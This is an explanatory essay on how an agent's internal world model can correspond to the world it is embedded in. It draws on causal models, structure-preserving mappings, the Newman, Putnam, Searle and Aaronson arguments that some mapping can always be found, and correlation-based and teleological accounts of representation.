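# How an agent's model of the world can correspond to the world it is part of

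## The question and the concepts it needs

A world model is the part of an agent's internal state that describes the world, or that people take to describe it. An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as an animal, a person or a robot, and the world is everything there is, including the agent. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting. AI researchers have since applied the term "world model" to many kinds of system, and according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from Shanghai AI Laboratory, they do not agree on what a world model is. An older and more basic problem is that a world model is itself a physical thing, a pattern in nerve cells or computer memory, and it is not obvious how one physical thing can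 be true or false of another.

A digital thermometer is a simple example of the problem. Suppose the display on the wall reads 21 °C. The reading is right if the air in the room is at 21 °C and wrong if it is at 15 °C. In the second case the reading is wrong even if the kitchen next door is at exactly 21 °C, because the reading is about this room. What ties it to this room? The essay *Cartographic Processes* offers a causal answer: the air acts on the sensor, the sensor on the circuits, and the circuits on the display, and no accurate map forms without some such process. The same essay also contains an example that is difficult for a purely causal answer to explain. A thermostat also connects a number and a room, and the two end up matching, but it does this by changing the room's temperature to match the number.

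Two conditions from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) apply to the thermometer. A representation that gets its target wrong must still count as a representation of that target. And representation has a direction: the reading is about the room, while the room is not about the reading. Philosophers who hold that truth consists in a relation to reality defend some form of the correspondence theory of truth, and that theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* presents it, has two blanks in it, one for the relation and one for the portion of reality. An engineer can fill in both for a thermometer. For an agent's world model neither is easy. In what follows a correspondence is a mapping between world and model that preserves some stated structure. (Some authors call the world the territory and the model the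 map.)

### Agents outside the world and inside it

Most formal theories of rational action place the agent outside the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

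Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the mathematical counterpart of Alexei. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so it is computationally more powerful than any environment it models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that, as a result, if the environment contains a second AIXI agent, the true environment is not among those the first agent considers.

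Work on AI systems mostly keeps the separation. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* adopts a formalism in which the environment has a hidden state, the agent's action changes that state by a fixed probabilistic rule, and a second fixed rule turns the state into a partial observation. Correspondence looks easy here because whoever specified the states and the observation rule has already settled what the agent's beliefs are about.

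Nobody has done this for an embedded agent, one that is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant describe one called Emmy, who has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. No boundary in nature separates her observations from other events. Her model has to leave things out, and a complete model would have to include her model, which raises problems of size and self-reference.

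### A heated room

Consider a room with a heater, a window, a temperature sensor, and an agent that keeps a record of the sensor's reading. Five variables describe the room, each with two possible values.

| Variable | Values | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| H, the heater | on, off | anyone may switch it |
| O, the window | open, closed | open with probability 0.2 |
| T, the room | warm, cold | warm exactly when H is on and O is closed |
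| S, the sensor | warm, cold | copies T, with error 0.1 |
| R, the agent's memory | warm, cold | copies S, with error 0.1 |

The agent's model is simpler and has no variable for the window. Its three variables form a chain, h → t → s, and each arrow copies its input with error 0.1, so in the model, switching the heater on makes the room warm with probability 0.9.

Both the room and the chain are causal models: variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule that sets each variable from its direct causes. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, use the probabilistic version, a causal Bayesian network, in which the arrows form no loops and each variable has a probability distribution given its direct causes. The product of these distributions gives the probability of any complete state:

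P(H, O, T, S, R) = P(H) · P(O) · P(T | H, O) · P(S | T) · P(R | S)

An intervention replaces the rule for one or more variables and leaves the other rules alone. The notation do(S = warm) means that someone sets the sensor to "warm" from outside, which cuts the arrow from T to S. With the heater on, the room is warm with probability 0.8. An observer who then sees the sensor read "warm" should raise that probability to 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97, but one who forced the sensor to read "warm" should stay at 0.8, having learned nothing about the air.

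Interventions on the heater also show how far the agent's model is off.

| Intervention | Room warm, in the world | Room warm, in the model | Sensor reads warm, in the world | Sensor reads warm, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater on | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Heater off | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The comparison depends on knowing which action in the room counts as do(h = on). Jørgensen and his co-authors show why this knowledge can't be taken for granted, using a dialogue between two characters, Omar and Sofia. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar sets B to 5 with an action that also sets A to 1. Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well, and he tries again until the results match her prediction. No result could have counted against her. If "intervening on B" means "fixing B while leaving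 A unchanged", her prediction is true by definition and would hold even if B caused A.

The same problem arises with the heated room. Pointing a hair dryer at the sensor may also warm the air, so anyone testing the model has to decide whether this action counts as do(S = warm) before looking at what happened to T. A correspondence therefore has to pair actions with interventions, as well as variables with variables, without relying on the outcome.

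### Mappings that preserve structure

In logic and set theory, a structure is a set of objects with relations among them. Here the objects are the variables, and the relation is "is a direct cause of", drawn as an arrow. The room has five objects and four arrows, H → T, O → T, T → S and S → R. The model has three objects and two arrows.

An isomorphism pairs the objects of two structures one to one, with none left over, so that a relation holds on one side exactly when the corresponding relation holds on the other. The condition on relations limits which one-to-one pairings qualify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* pairs the letters A to Z with the numbers 1 to 26 and remarks that any letter could have gone with 1. This is true if the pairing only has to be one to one, but if alphabetical order must also match numerical order, the only possible pairing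 is A with 1, B with 2, and so on.

Considering only the arrows, the agent's model is isomorphic to the part of the room H → T → S. It cannot be isomorphic to the whole room, because the model has three variables and the room has five. The same pairing is an injection into the whole room, because no two of the model's variables map to the same variable in the room, although O and R have no counterpart in the model.

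A homomorphism also preserves structure, but it may merge different things into one. Suppes uses measurement as his example in *Measurement theory and engineering*. Measurement needs such merging because two rods of the same length should get the same number. Rizza (2025) gives the exact condition. Suppose that ≺ orders some objects and f assigns them numbers. Then f is a strong homomorphism if, for any objects a and b, a ≺ b holds exactly when f(a) < f(b). For an ordinary homomorphism, a ≺ b only has to imply f(a) < f(b).

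The heater and window together have four settings, and a ≺ b means that setting a leaves the room colder than setting b. Three of the settings leave the room equally cold, and "heater on, window closed" leaves it warmer. Assigning 1 to "heater on, window closed" and 0 to the other three gives a strong homomorphism that merges those three settings into one. Assigning 3 to "heater on, window closed" and 0, 1 and 2 to the others satisfies only the ordinary condition, because 0 is less than 1 but the settings with those numbers leave the room equally cold.

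All these terms apply to structures, but a room is air, brick and wiring, not a structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that calling a piece of the physical world isomorphic to anything is, at first sight, a category mistake; someone must first say what structure the target has, and the same target can have several. The heated room's structure came from choosing five variables. Another observer might have described the room by its air currents or by the positions of its molecules.

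### Two directions of mapping

Pairing h with H, t with T and s with S maps the model's variables to the world's variables. Gabriele Contessa's account of representation, which the encyclopedia also describes, maps in the same direction, with each relevant object in the model denoting exactly one object in the target. Such a mapping should be an injection, because otherwise the model represents one thing twice. The mapping fails when a model variable has no counterpart in the world, as in models of the ether.

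Other authors map the world's states onto the model's states. Jørgensen and colleagues, for example, define a representation as a set of functions that take low-level features, such as the pixels of an image, to the few variables of a causal model. Measurement theory maps in the same direction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* gives the rods as the reason the theory uses many-to-one mappings. In the heated room, the mapping keeps H, T and S and discards O and R. The five two-valued variables have 32 combinations, and the rule for T excludes half of them. The remaining 16 map to only six of the model's eight states. No state of the room maps to the other two, in which the heater is off and the room is warm, because these states are possible in the model but cannot occur in the room.

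So the same correspondence is one-to-one in its variables and many-to-one in its states. If one author requires an injection and another requires states to be merged, they may be describing the same arrangement, the first in terms of variables and the second in terms of states.

### What a definition has to do

A definition of "this is a model of that" has to allow for error. The wiki page *World model*, written for researchers who study agents mathematically, rejects isomorphism as too strict, usually rejects homomorphism too, and calls for an error parameter ε > 0. For the heated room, ε = 0.1 is enough, because after someone switches the heater, the model's probabilities for t and s are all within 0.1 of the true ones. A single number is not always enough, since one model may be right about the heater and wrong about the sensor, and another the reverse. For such cases the page suggests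 a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of models unranked. The parameter ε measures how good a model of the room is, but a very bad model of the room must still count as a model of the room, so something other than closeness of fit has to make it one.

The definition must also allow coarse descriptions. Emmy cannot track molecules, and MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, a companion text by Demski and Garrabrant, points out that an agent smaller than its world needs models that deal in things like tables and chairs. In *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, Ay and Löhr (2015) make this difference in detail precise by defining two collections of events, those that an outside observer can distinguish and those that the agent can. With only its sensor, the agent cannot distinguish a room with the heater off from a room with the heater on and the window open. The chain h → t → s is nearly right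 as long as the window is opened and closed in its usual pattern. If someone wedges it open, the model still gives a probability of 0.9 for a warm room when the heater is on, but the true probability is 0. A coarse model corresponds to the world only under some interventions, so the definition should include a list of them.

Accidental matches are harder to deal with. The mathematics of a pendulum also fits a certain electric circuit, but a drawing of the pendulum is not a drawing of the circuit. The heated room also has an accidental match, which maps h to T, t to S and s to R. Each of these arrows in the world copies its input with error 0.1, exactly as in the model. Judged by fit alone, the agent would have a perfect model of its sensor and memory but only an approximate model of its heater. Some philosophers argue that with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, one can always find a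 match. In the discussion of *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) had a practical reason to want such matches excluded. He wanted to tell from a robot vacuum cleaner's internals whether it had acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology or had merely recorded some videos of people, and a definition that accepts every match cannot separate these cases.

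Finally, the definition has to work for an agent inside the world. *Cartographic Processes* places map and territory in one larger causal model and allows the territory to include the map. Likewise, in the heated room, R is a physical variable like T, so a magnet near the memory chip can carry out do(R = warm) and change the agent's record without changing the air. Nothing comparable can happen to Alexei, because his observations are stipulated. For an embedded agent, the definition has to start from the whole causal model and specify in physical terms which part is the agent, which of the agent's states make up its model of the world, and which events are its observations.

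## Thought experiments: why some mapping can always be found

The accidental match in the heated room pairs the model's heater, room and sensor with the world's room, sensor and memory. It exists because three of the room's variables happen to form a suitable chain. Several philosophers have argued that a match doesn't require such a coincidence, because if any mapping is allowed, every model matches almost every part of the world.

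### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell asked what people can know about events that nobody perceives. The book marks his rejection of phenomenalism, the view that no such events exist, as Demopoulos and Friedman note in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Russell thought that they do exist, but that people can know only their structure. He reasoned that when someone hears notes of different pitches, the stimuli reaching the ear must also differ and must form a series that corresponds to the series of pitches. The listener still doesn't know what the stimuli are like in themselves.

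The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He wrote that two systems have the same structure when an isomorphism connects them. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. A drawing with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other has the same structure as the group, even though dots and lines are nothing like people and their relationships.

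Newman took Russell to be claiming that some relation R gives the unperceived world a certain structure W, without claiming anything further about R. He objected that this is true of any collection with the right number of members. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let B be a set of objects with a relation S that gives it the structure W, and let A be any set with as many members as B.
2. Choose a one-to-one pairing g of A with B. One exists because the sets are equally large.
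3. Define R on A by this rule: R(x, y) holds exactly when S(g(x), g(y)) holds.
4. Then g preserves the relation in both directions, so A with R has the structure W.

If A is larger than B, the same steps work on part of A. The agent's chain h → t → s therefore has the same structure as a teacup, the Moon and a shoe, under the relation that holds only from the teacup to the Moon and from the Moon to the shoe.

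A defender of Russell might exclude a relation that is only a list of pairs as fictitious, and insist on a real one. Newman answered with four events named a, α, β and γ and a structure in which a is related to each of the other three, which are not related to each other. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces this structure, and it isn't just a list. To exclude it, the defender must call it trivial and demand an important relation. But Newman saw no way to rank relations by importance when all anyone knows about them is which things they connect.

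The claim is no longer trivial if the relation is specified before anyone looks for a match. If the relation is "is a direct cause of", the teacup and the Moon no longer qualify. Newman proposed a similar relation between events, "causal proximity", which people would know directly. Russell would then have had to accept that people know something about the unperceived world besides its structure, and Newman remarked that critics could ask why they should not know other such things too. Anyone who defines world models by causal relations must say what causation is without defining it as whatever relation makes the model fit.

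### Putnam's permutation argument

We need words or thoughts that refer to a relation to specify it in advance, but Hilary Putnam argued that fitting the facts does not determine what words refer to. His argument uses a permutation, a rearrangement that sends each object in the world to exactly one object. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* gives the standard illustration, in which the word "cat" applies to cherries.

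The thermometer on the wall provides an example. Let π be the permutation that swaps the living room with the kitchen and leaves everything else in place. Suppose we reinterpret "the living room" to refer to π(living room), which is the kitchen, and "warm" to apply to a thing x exactly when π⁻¹(x), the thing that π sends to x, is warm in the usual sense. The sentence "the living room is warm" is now about the kitchen, and it is true exactly when π⁻¹(kitchen) is warm in the usual sense. Since π⁻¹(kitchen) is the living room, the sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

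The example of rooms and warmth generalizes. If we apply a permutation to all objects, and to every set and relation built from them, an object's image belongs to a set's image exactly when the object belongs to the set. Every sentence therefore keeps its truth value when its words are reinterpreted to refer to the images. In a 1981 book, Putnam reinterpreted "cat" and "mat" so that "a cat is on a mat" is true in the same possible worlds as before, although in some of those worlds "cat" applies to cherries.

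Putnam did not believe that reference is this indeterminate. He aimed the argument at metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passes every test could be false. Button argues in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* that Putnam is largely immune to mathematical objections. The dispute is instead about whether anything besides the truth of sentences limits which interpretations are admissible.

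David Lewis thought that something besides a theory's truth must fix what its words refer to. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, traces the problem to the idea that the words of a complete theory refer to whatever would make the theory true. On that idea, almost any consistent theory is true, provided the world contains enough things, a result Lewis credits Newman with anticipating. One might add a causal requirement, for example that "the living room" must refer to the room that causes people to use those words. Putnam answers that this requirement is just more theory, because it consists of further sentences, and a permutation can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else.

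Lewis replies that the requirement applies to the interpretation itself. Under the permuted interpretation, the sentence "the living room causes people to say 'the living room'" is true. But the kitchen still doesn't cause them to say it, so the interpretation doesn't meet the requirement. His reply doesn't depend on stating the requirement in words that Putnam would accept as unambiguous. Lewis grants that a sceptic can always challenge its words, but he distinguishes winning such a debate from being right.

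The requirement that Lewis himself favoured restricts what words can refer to. Most sets are miscellaneous, and only a few contain things that are objectively alike. Lewis called these few more eligible as referents, and philosophers usually call them more natural. Eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. Lewis ranked the fundamental properties that physics discovers, such as mass and charge, highest. He ranked other classes lower the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to these properties. The permuted meaning of "warm" ranks below the usual one because its definition includes the definition of "warm" and adds the swap.

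This restriction relies on physics to determine what is natural, and it assumes that some classes are objectively better than others. Putnam called Lewis's elite classes "spooky". The chain of definitions from mass and charge to a warm room is also very long, and nobody has written it out. Lewis weighs the eligibility of the referents against how much of the theory comes out true, and he admits that how to balance the two is vague. He accepts that some indeterminacy will remain. In an example from W. V. Quine, a word that seems to mean "rabbit" might instead mean "undetached part of a rabbit", and Lewis thinks such parts are hardly less eligible than rabbits.

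### Putnam's rock

Putnam's 1988 argument is about physical processes rather than words. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system, including a rock, implements every automaton of the simplest kind, which receives no inputs. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof and then looks for a definition of implementation under which it fails.

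As Chalmers reads Putnam, a system implements an automaton if its physical states can be mapped to the automaton's states so that its physical changes follow the automaton's rule. Putnam also assumes that an ordinary system is never in the same total state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps altering it.

A traffic light that shows red, green and amber for one minute each, then repeats, is an automaton with three states. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s₁ be the set of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to s₇. These sets do not overlap, because the rock never repeats a total state. We can therefore map s₁, s₄ and s₇ to red, s₂ and s₅ to green, and s₃ and s₆ to amber.

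| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| State of the traffic light | red | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

"Red" now stands for the physical state "s₁ or s₄ or s₇", "green" for "s₂ or s₅", and "amber" for "s₃ or s₆". During these seven minutes the rock always goes from red to green, from green to amber and from amber to red. If a matching sequence of states were enough to make something a model, the rock would be a perfect model of the traffic light. It would also be a perfect model of a faulty light that reaches amber at 12:02 and stays there, because someone could relabel s₃ through s₇ as amber.

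Some critics object that "s₁ or s₄ or s₇" is not a natural state. Chalmers does not rely on this objection because, unlike Lewis, he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. He asks instead what the rock would have done in other circumstances. An implementation must go from red to green however it came to be red, and Putnam's mapping does not guarantee this. If someone had kicked the rock at 12:01, it might have entered a state that is not in the table. The mapping also leaves out states that the automaton could be in but never reaches during the seven minutes. If the traffic light also had a fault mode in which it flashed amber indefinitely, the rule would cover that state, but nothing in the rock would correspond to it.

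This is a demand for counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened, and Chalmers concedes that a slightly better rock can satisfy it. The rock needs a clock, meaning a part that runs reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, meaning a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. Write [i, j] for the state in which the clock is at step i and the dial is at position j. For the traffic light with a fault mode, the mapping is as follows:

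- [1, 1], [4, 1], [7, 1] and so on count as red.
- [2, 1], [5, 1], [8, 1] and so on count as green.
- [3, 1], [6, 1], [9, 1] and so on count as amber.
- Every state with the dial at position 2 counts as flashing.

However the rock gets into [4, 1], it moves to [5, 1], so red reliably leads to green. If someone had turned the dial to 2, the rock would have stayed in the flashing state, as the rule requires. The same construction works for any automaton without inputs, using one dial position for each sequence of states. It needs a clock that never runs out of new states, which Chalmers considers realistic enough. Clocks and dials are common (a mark on a rock can serve as a dial), so Putnam's result holds with little change. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind, because each of their states has only one possible successor.

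When an automaton takes inputs, a state can have several possible successors. A traffic light with a pedestrian button goes from green to amber if someone presses the button and otherwise stays green. A clock and a dial can't imitate this, because the clock runs the same way whether or not anyone presses the button. Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement automata with inputs and outputs, and claimed only that anything with the right outward behaviour implements them. Chalmers shows that this claim also fails, but that it holds for any system that has a dial and a complete record of its inputs. Suppose one device answers 0 to every number, and another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If the first device has a dial and a record of every number it has received, we can map each possible record to the state the second device would have reached after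 those numbers. The first device then implements the second, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

Flint's robot vacuum cleaner raises the same difficulty, because its stored videos of people are a record of inputs. If a definition requires only the right changes of state in response to the right inputs, a robot with a full set of videos could count as containing any psychological theory that would lead to the same behaviour.

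To exclude such cases, Chalmers uses automata whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and these regions must affect one another as the automaton's rule requires for every combination of their states, including combinations that never occur. For example, the rule for a junction with two traffic lights might be that a light may turn green only if the other is red. A rock with a clock in each half has two parts, but neither half responds to the other, so setting the second half to "green" would not stop the first from turning green.

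This restriction rules out rocks, but Chalmers found that it still admits some systems it should exclude and excludes some it should admit. It admits a system in which every part stores a copy of what all the parts contained a moment before. With three parts, such a system triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, so nobody will encounter one in practice. Chalmers left open what further condition would exclude it. The restriction also excludes some genuine implementations. A computer with virtual memory may keep the same variable in different places at different times, so no fixed region corresponds to it. But if the parts may overlap freely, the definition reduces to the weaker one. Someone applying this definition therefore has to decide what counts as a separate part and know how the system would respond to changes that may never happen.

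### Searle's wall and the waterfall

John Searle drew a broader conclusion than Putnam. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he grants that a computer can simulate the brain, just as it can simulate the weather, and asks whether the brain itself is a computer. He argues that nothing is a computer by virtue of its physics alone, so what a thing computes would depend on the observer. Under a suitable interpretation, he says, even the wall behind him implements Wordstar, a word-processing program.

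Chalmers answers the wall example in the same way as the rock example. Even if someone matches the wall's states with Wordstar's, the wall would almost certainly not have responded to other circumstances as Wordstar would. He accepts a weaker form of Searle's point, that one system can implement many automata and an observer may choose which to describe, though each description is still objectively right or wrong. Whether this is harmless is disputed. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, holds that such simultaneous implementation undermines the claim that implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind. For world models, simultaneous implementation means that more than one match may remain after the false ones are excluded.

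The waterfall argument is similar but uses a system with many possible starting points. Aaronson (2011) sets it out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* in order to refute it. The laws of physics take each initial state of a waterfall to a final state. If those laws are reversible, different initial states lead to different final states. Suppose someone wants three initial states and their final states to compute the function that takes 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. They can label the initial states 1, 2 and 3, and the corresponding final states 2, 3 and 1. With enough states, the same trick works for any one-to-one function on a finite set, including one that encodes good moves in chess. The labels cover every initial state in the chosen set, including those that never occur, so checking what would have happened from a different starting point in the set does not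 rule out the mapping.

Aaronson asks how someone would use the waterfall to play chess. The player would have to translate the position on the board into an initial state, let the water fall, and translate the final state back into a move. To choose a translation that gives a good move, the player must already know the good moves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that uses similar time and memory. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing and the translation does all the computation. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the same point with the list 1, 2, 3 and so on. By the reasoning used for the rock, this list implements any computation because one can pair each number with a step, but the pairing merely lists the steps of the computation.

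Not every translation is empty in this way, and complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, offers a way to tell the difference. To identify the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, theorists look for problems to which all the others can be translated. They allow only translations by a weaker machine, for example one whose working memory grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If the translation could take polynomial time, it could solve the original problem without using the problem it translates to, and every problem would count as hardest. Aaronson applies the same rule to the waterfall. A claim that it plays chess has content only if the translation uses a method too weak to solve chess, or to simulate the waterfall, by itself.

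The rule depends on how the states are written down. If people wrote every whole number as a list of its prime factors, finding the factors would take no work. Aaronson therefore requires a "reasonable" encoding of the waterfall's states, but deciding what is reasonable raises much the same question Lewis faced in deciding what is natural. Complexity theory also measures how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so it treats the something like 10⁶⁰ steps needed for perfect play on an ordinary chessboard as a constant, because the board never grows. Aaronson replies that in practice such absurd constants rarely spoil the theory's explanations. The rule is also of little use for small models. Working out a traffic light's next colour is so easy that hardly any method is too weak to do it, so the rule cannot distinguish a translation that only reads the answer off the model from one that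 computes the answer itself.

### A match that survives every restriction

A thought experiment can refute a definition with a single case. The rock shows that a matching sequence of states does not make something a model, and the device that always answers 0 shows that correct responses to every input do not establish what is happening inside. The replies add conditions that exclude these cases, but the accidental match in the heated room shows that meeting them all is still not enough.

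That match meets all four standards. It uses the relation "is a direct cause of", which was specified in advance, as Newman's objection requires. A sensor and a memory chip are no less natural than a heater, so Lewis's restriction does not exclude the match. The room, the sensor and the memory are separate parts, and each would pass on its state with the same error whatever state someone put it in, as Chalmers requires. The mapping has three pairs, so it hides no computation of the kind Aaronson objects to.

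Yet the agent's model is supposed to be about the heater and the air. Something other than a match between the two structures must make it so, perhaps how the agent acquired the model or what the agent uses it for.

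## Definitions from correlation, function and belief

A state inside an agent might be about the air in a room because the two vary together, because some process shaped the state to track the air, or because the state encodes a belief about the air. None of these definitions requires the arrows in the agent's model to match causal arrows in the world, so each needs another way to rule out accidental matches.

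### Correlation across environments

The symbol grounding problem asks how a symbol in a brain or a computer comes to be about anything. Armstrong (2018), in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, proposed a solution that he called "derisively simple". An internal variable X is a symbol for an external variable x, over a set of environments E, if anyone who knows X can predict x well within E. One measure he suggests is mutual information:

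I(X; x) = U(x) − U(x | X)

Here U(x) is the entropy of x, the uncertainty about x in bits, and U(x | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X.

In the heated room, suppose people leave the heater on 62.5% of the time, so that the room is warm half the time. The agent's memory R then carries 0.32 bits about the room T, out of a possible 1 bit, and 0.53 bits about the sensor S. By this measure, the memory is a better symbol for the sensor than for the room. Whatever the percentages, the memory can't carry more information about the room than about the sensor, because information about the room reaches it only through the sensor.

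Armstrong finds the same pattern in a thermostat. He compares the thermostat with a human who badly wants to report the right temperature and may use any instrument, and with an idealised superintelligent robot that has the same aim.

| Environments | Thermostat | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| Typical conditions | wrong if its thermometer stands in the sun | accurate | accurate |
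| A rather dumb adversary interferes | wrong | mostly accurate | accurate |
| A very intelligent adversary interferes | wrong | wrong | accurate |
| Every possible environment | wrong in many | wrong in many | wrong in some |

Unlike the human and the robot, the thermostat cannot move a thermometer out of the sun. In the laboratory, the thermostat's internal variable matches both the temperature and the current in the wire from the thermometer. In typical conditions, the temperature and the current no longer match, and the variable follows the current. Armstrong therefore concludes that "measuring current" describes the thermostat better than "measuring temperature".

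Armstrong makes a similar point about a neural network that has learned to tell black cats from white dogs. On its training pictures, the network's output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well. He thinks it is meaningless to ask which one the output stands for until someone shows the network a white cat or a black dog.

Searle denied that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. Armstrong thinks the thermostat's real defect is that its internal variable tracks temperature in so few environments, which makes understanding a matter of degree. He is less sure what to conclude about a human who has been fooled by a clever adversary. The right information might correct the human's estimate, but no information would correct the thermostat.

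The answer depends on which environments are in E, and the definition doesn't specify them. Armstrong's later example of an intruder in a greenhouse makes this difficulty easier to see. A door alarm misses a burglar who climbs through a window, and a heat camera, the better detector, misses one who first sprays its lens. If the second burglar then walks in through the door, the alarm catches him and the camera doesn't, so neither detector works in every environment where the other does. Armstrong expects better detectors to work in more of the environments that are probable given what people know about the world. Comparing detectors then requires a probability distribution over environments as well as a list of them.

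### How to choose the variables

The definition also takes X and x as given. In *Finding the variables* (2019), Armstrong asks how to find them and shows that looking for a high correlation is the wrong way to do it.

Let X be a guard's belief that someone is in the greenhouse. Some x will match X almost perfectly, for example "there is an intruder whom the guard can see, or a convincing mannequin, or a gas that causes delusions", with a clause for each thing that could fool the guard. An observer could even define x as a list of the states of a nearby waterfall at the times when the guard believes there is an intruder. Armstrong therefore requires x to have a simple definition that makes sense without direct or indirect knowledge of X. He allows some exceptions. If X is a person's estimate of whether a swan is nearby, comparing how well it matches "swan" and "white swan" can show whether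 the person counts black swans as swans.

Choosing X by correlation fails for a different reason. A superintelligence with access to everything a person senses could compute an excellent estimate of the temperature. That estimate is a function of the person's internal state, so it qualifies as an X, even though the person does not have such an estimate and could not produce one. Similarly, a search for the best X could find a model of human psychology in Flint's robot vacuum cleaner even if the robot has only stored videos.

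Armstrong would instead pick out X by how the agent uses a concept. He would look at a computer program's named variables, or at the parts of a person's brain that become active on hearing "are you feeling hot?" and the parts that correspond to answering "yes". If someone has an accurate gut feeling about whom to trust but hardly ever uses it, Armstrong can't say whether the feeling is the relevant variable or only an input to the person's less accurate conscious judgement. The approach is also harder to apply to trained neural networks, because programmers do not name their internal variables.

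Correlation is a useful test once someone has chosen X and x for reasons other than how well they correlate. It shows that the feeling of heat is a poor guide to temperature and that the feeling of another person's presence is a good guide to intruders. But the test fails if someone adjusts either variable to raise the correlation. Adjusting x builds the agent's mistakes into the definition of what it is tracking, and adjusting X credits the agent with the work of whoever devised the function.

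### Function and error

Mutual information is symmetric, so the display on the wall carries as much information about the air as the air carries about the display, yet only the display is a representation. Defining representation by correlation also makes error hard to explain. If sunlight on the sensor makes the display read "warm" in a cold room, the display tracks "the air is warm or the sun is on the sensor" better than it tracks "the air is warm". If it represents the first condition, its reading is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

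In biology, a thing can have a function even when it fails to perform it, as a heart does when it stops pumping blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a representation represents depends, on teleological theories, on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Defenders of these theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

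Fred Dretske based his definition on information. A state indicates a condition if it occurs reliably when the condition holds, and it represents the condition if it has the function of indicating it. A state can acquire this function when an animal learns and the state comes to control a movement because of what it indicates. The state keeps this function even when it fails to indicate anything.

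Ruth Millikan looked instead at the system that uses the state. On her account, users still respond to a state because responding to it succeeded on some past occasions, and the state represents the condition that had to hold for them to succeed. For example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others of danger. Even if most slaps were false alarms, and so correlated only weakly with predators, a slap would still mean danger, since beavers still respond to slaps because doing so helped them when there was danger.

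The two approaches can disagree about the same organism. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads them down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill them. The magnets indicate the direction of the field, but the bacteria need water without oxygen. If someone uses a bar magnet to draw a bacterium upwards, its magnets still indicate the local field correctly, but they no longer point towards oxygen-free water. Dretske thought that the function of such a simple mechanism might be indeterminate, while Millikan held that the magnets represent the direction of oxygen-free water.

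Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, adopted a more general version in *Teleosemantics!* (2023). In his account, a symbol means whatever something, not necessarily evolution, has optimized it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map represents a territory and not the reverse. Changing either could improve the fit, but a map-maker changes the map. A thermostat changes the room to match its dial, so Demski's account does not count the dial as a map of the room.

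Demski also objects to the view that a symbol means whatever makes the whole map fit best. A blindfolded woman who believes she is in London but is in Paris may have a detailed mental map of her surroundings that is wrong in every part. A defender of best fit could say that her years of accurate beliefs still tie the map to London, but Demski doubts that the accurate beliefs will always outweigh the inaccurate ones. He also finds it odd that the meaning of one corner of a map should depend on all the others. If someone writes a love letter on a map, the marks worsen the overall fit without changing what the streets on the map represent.

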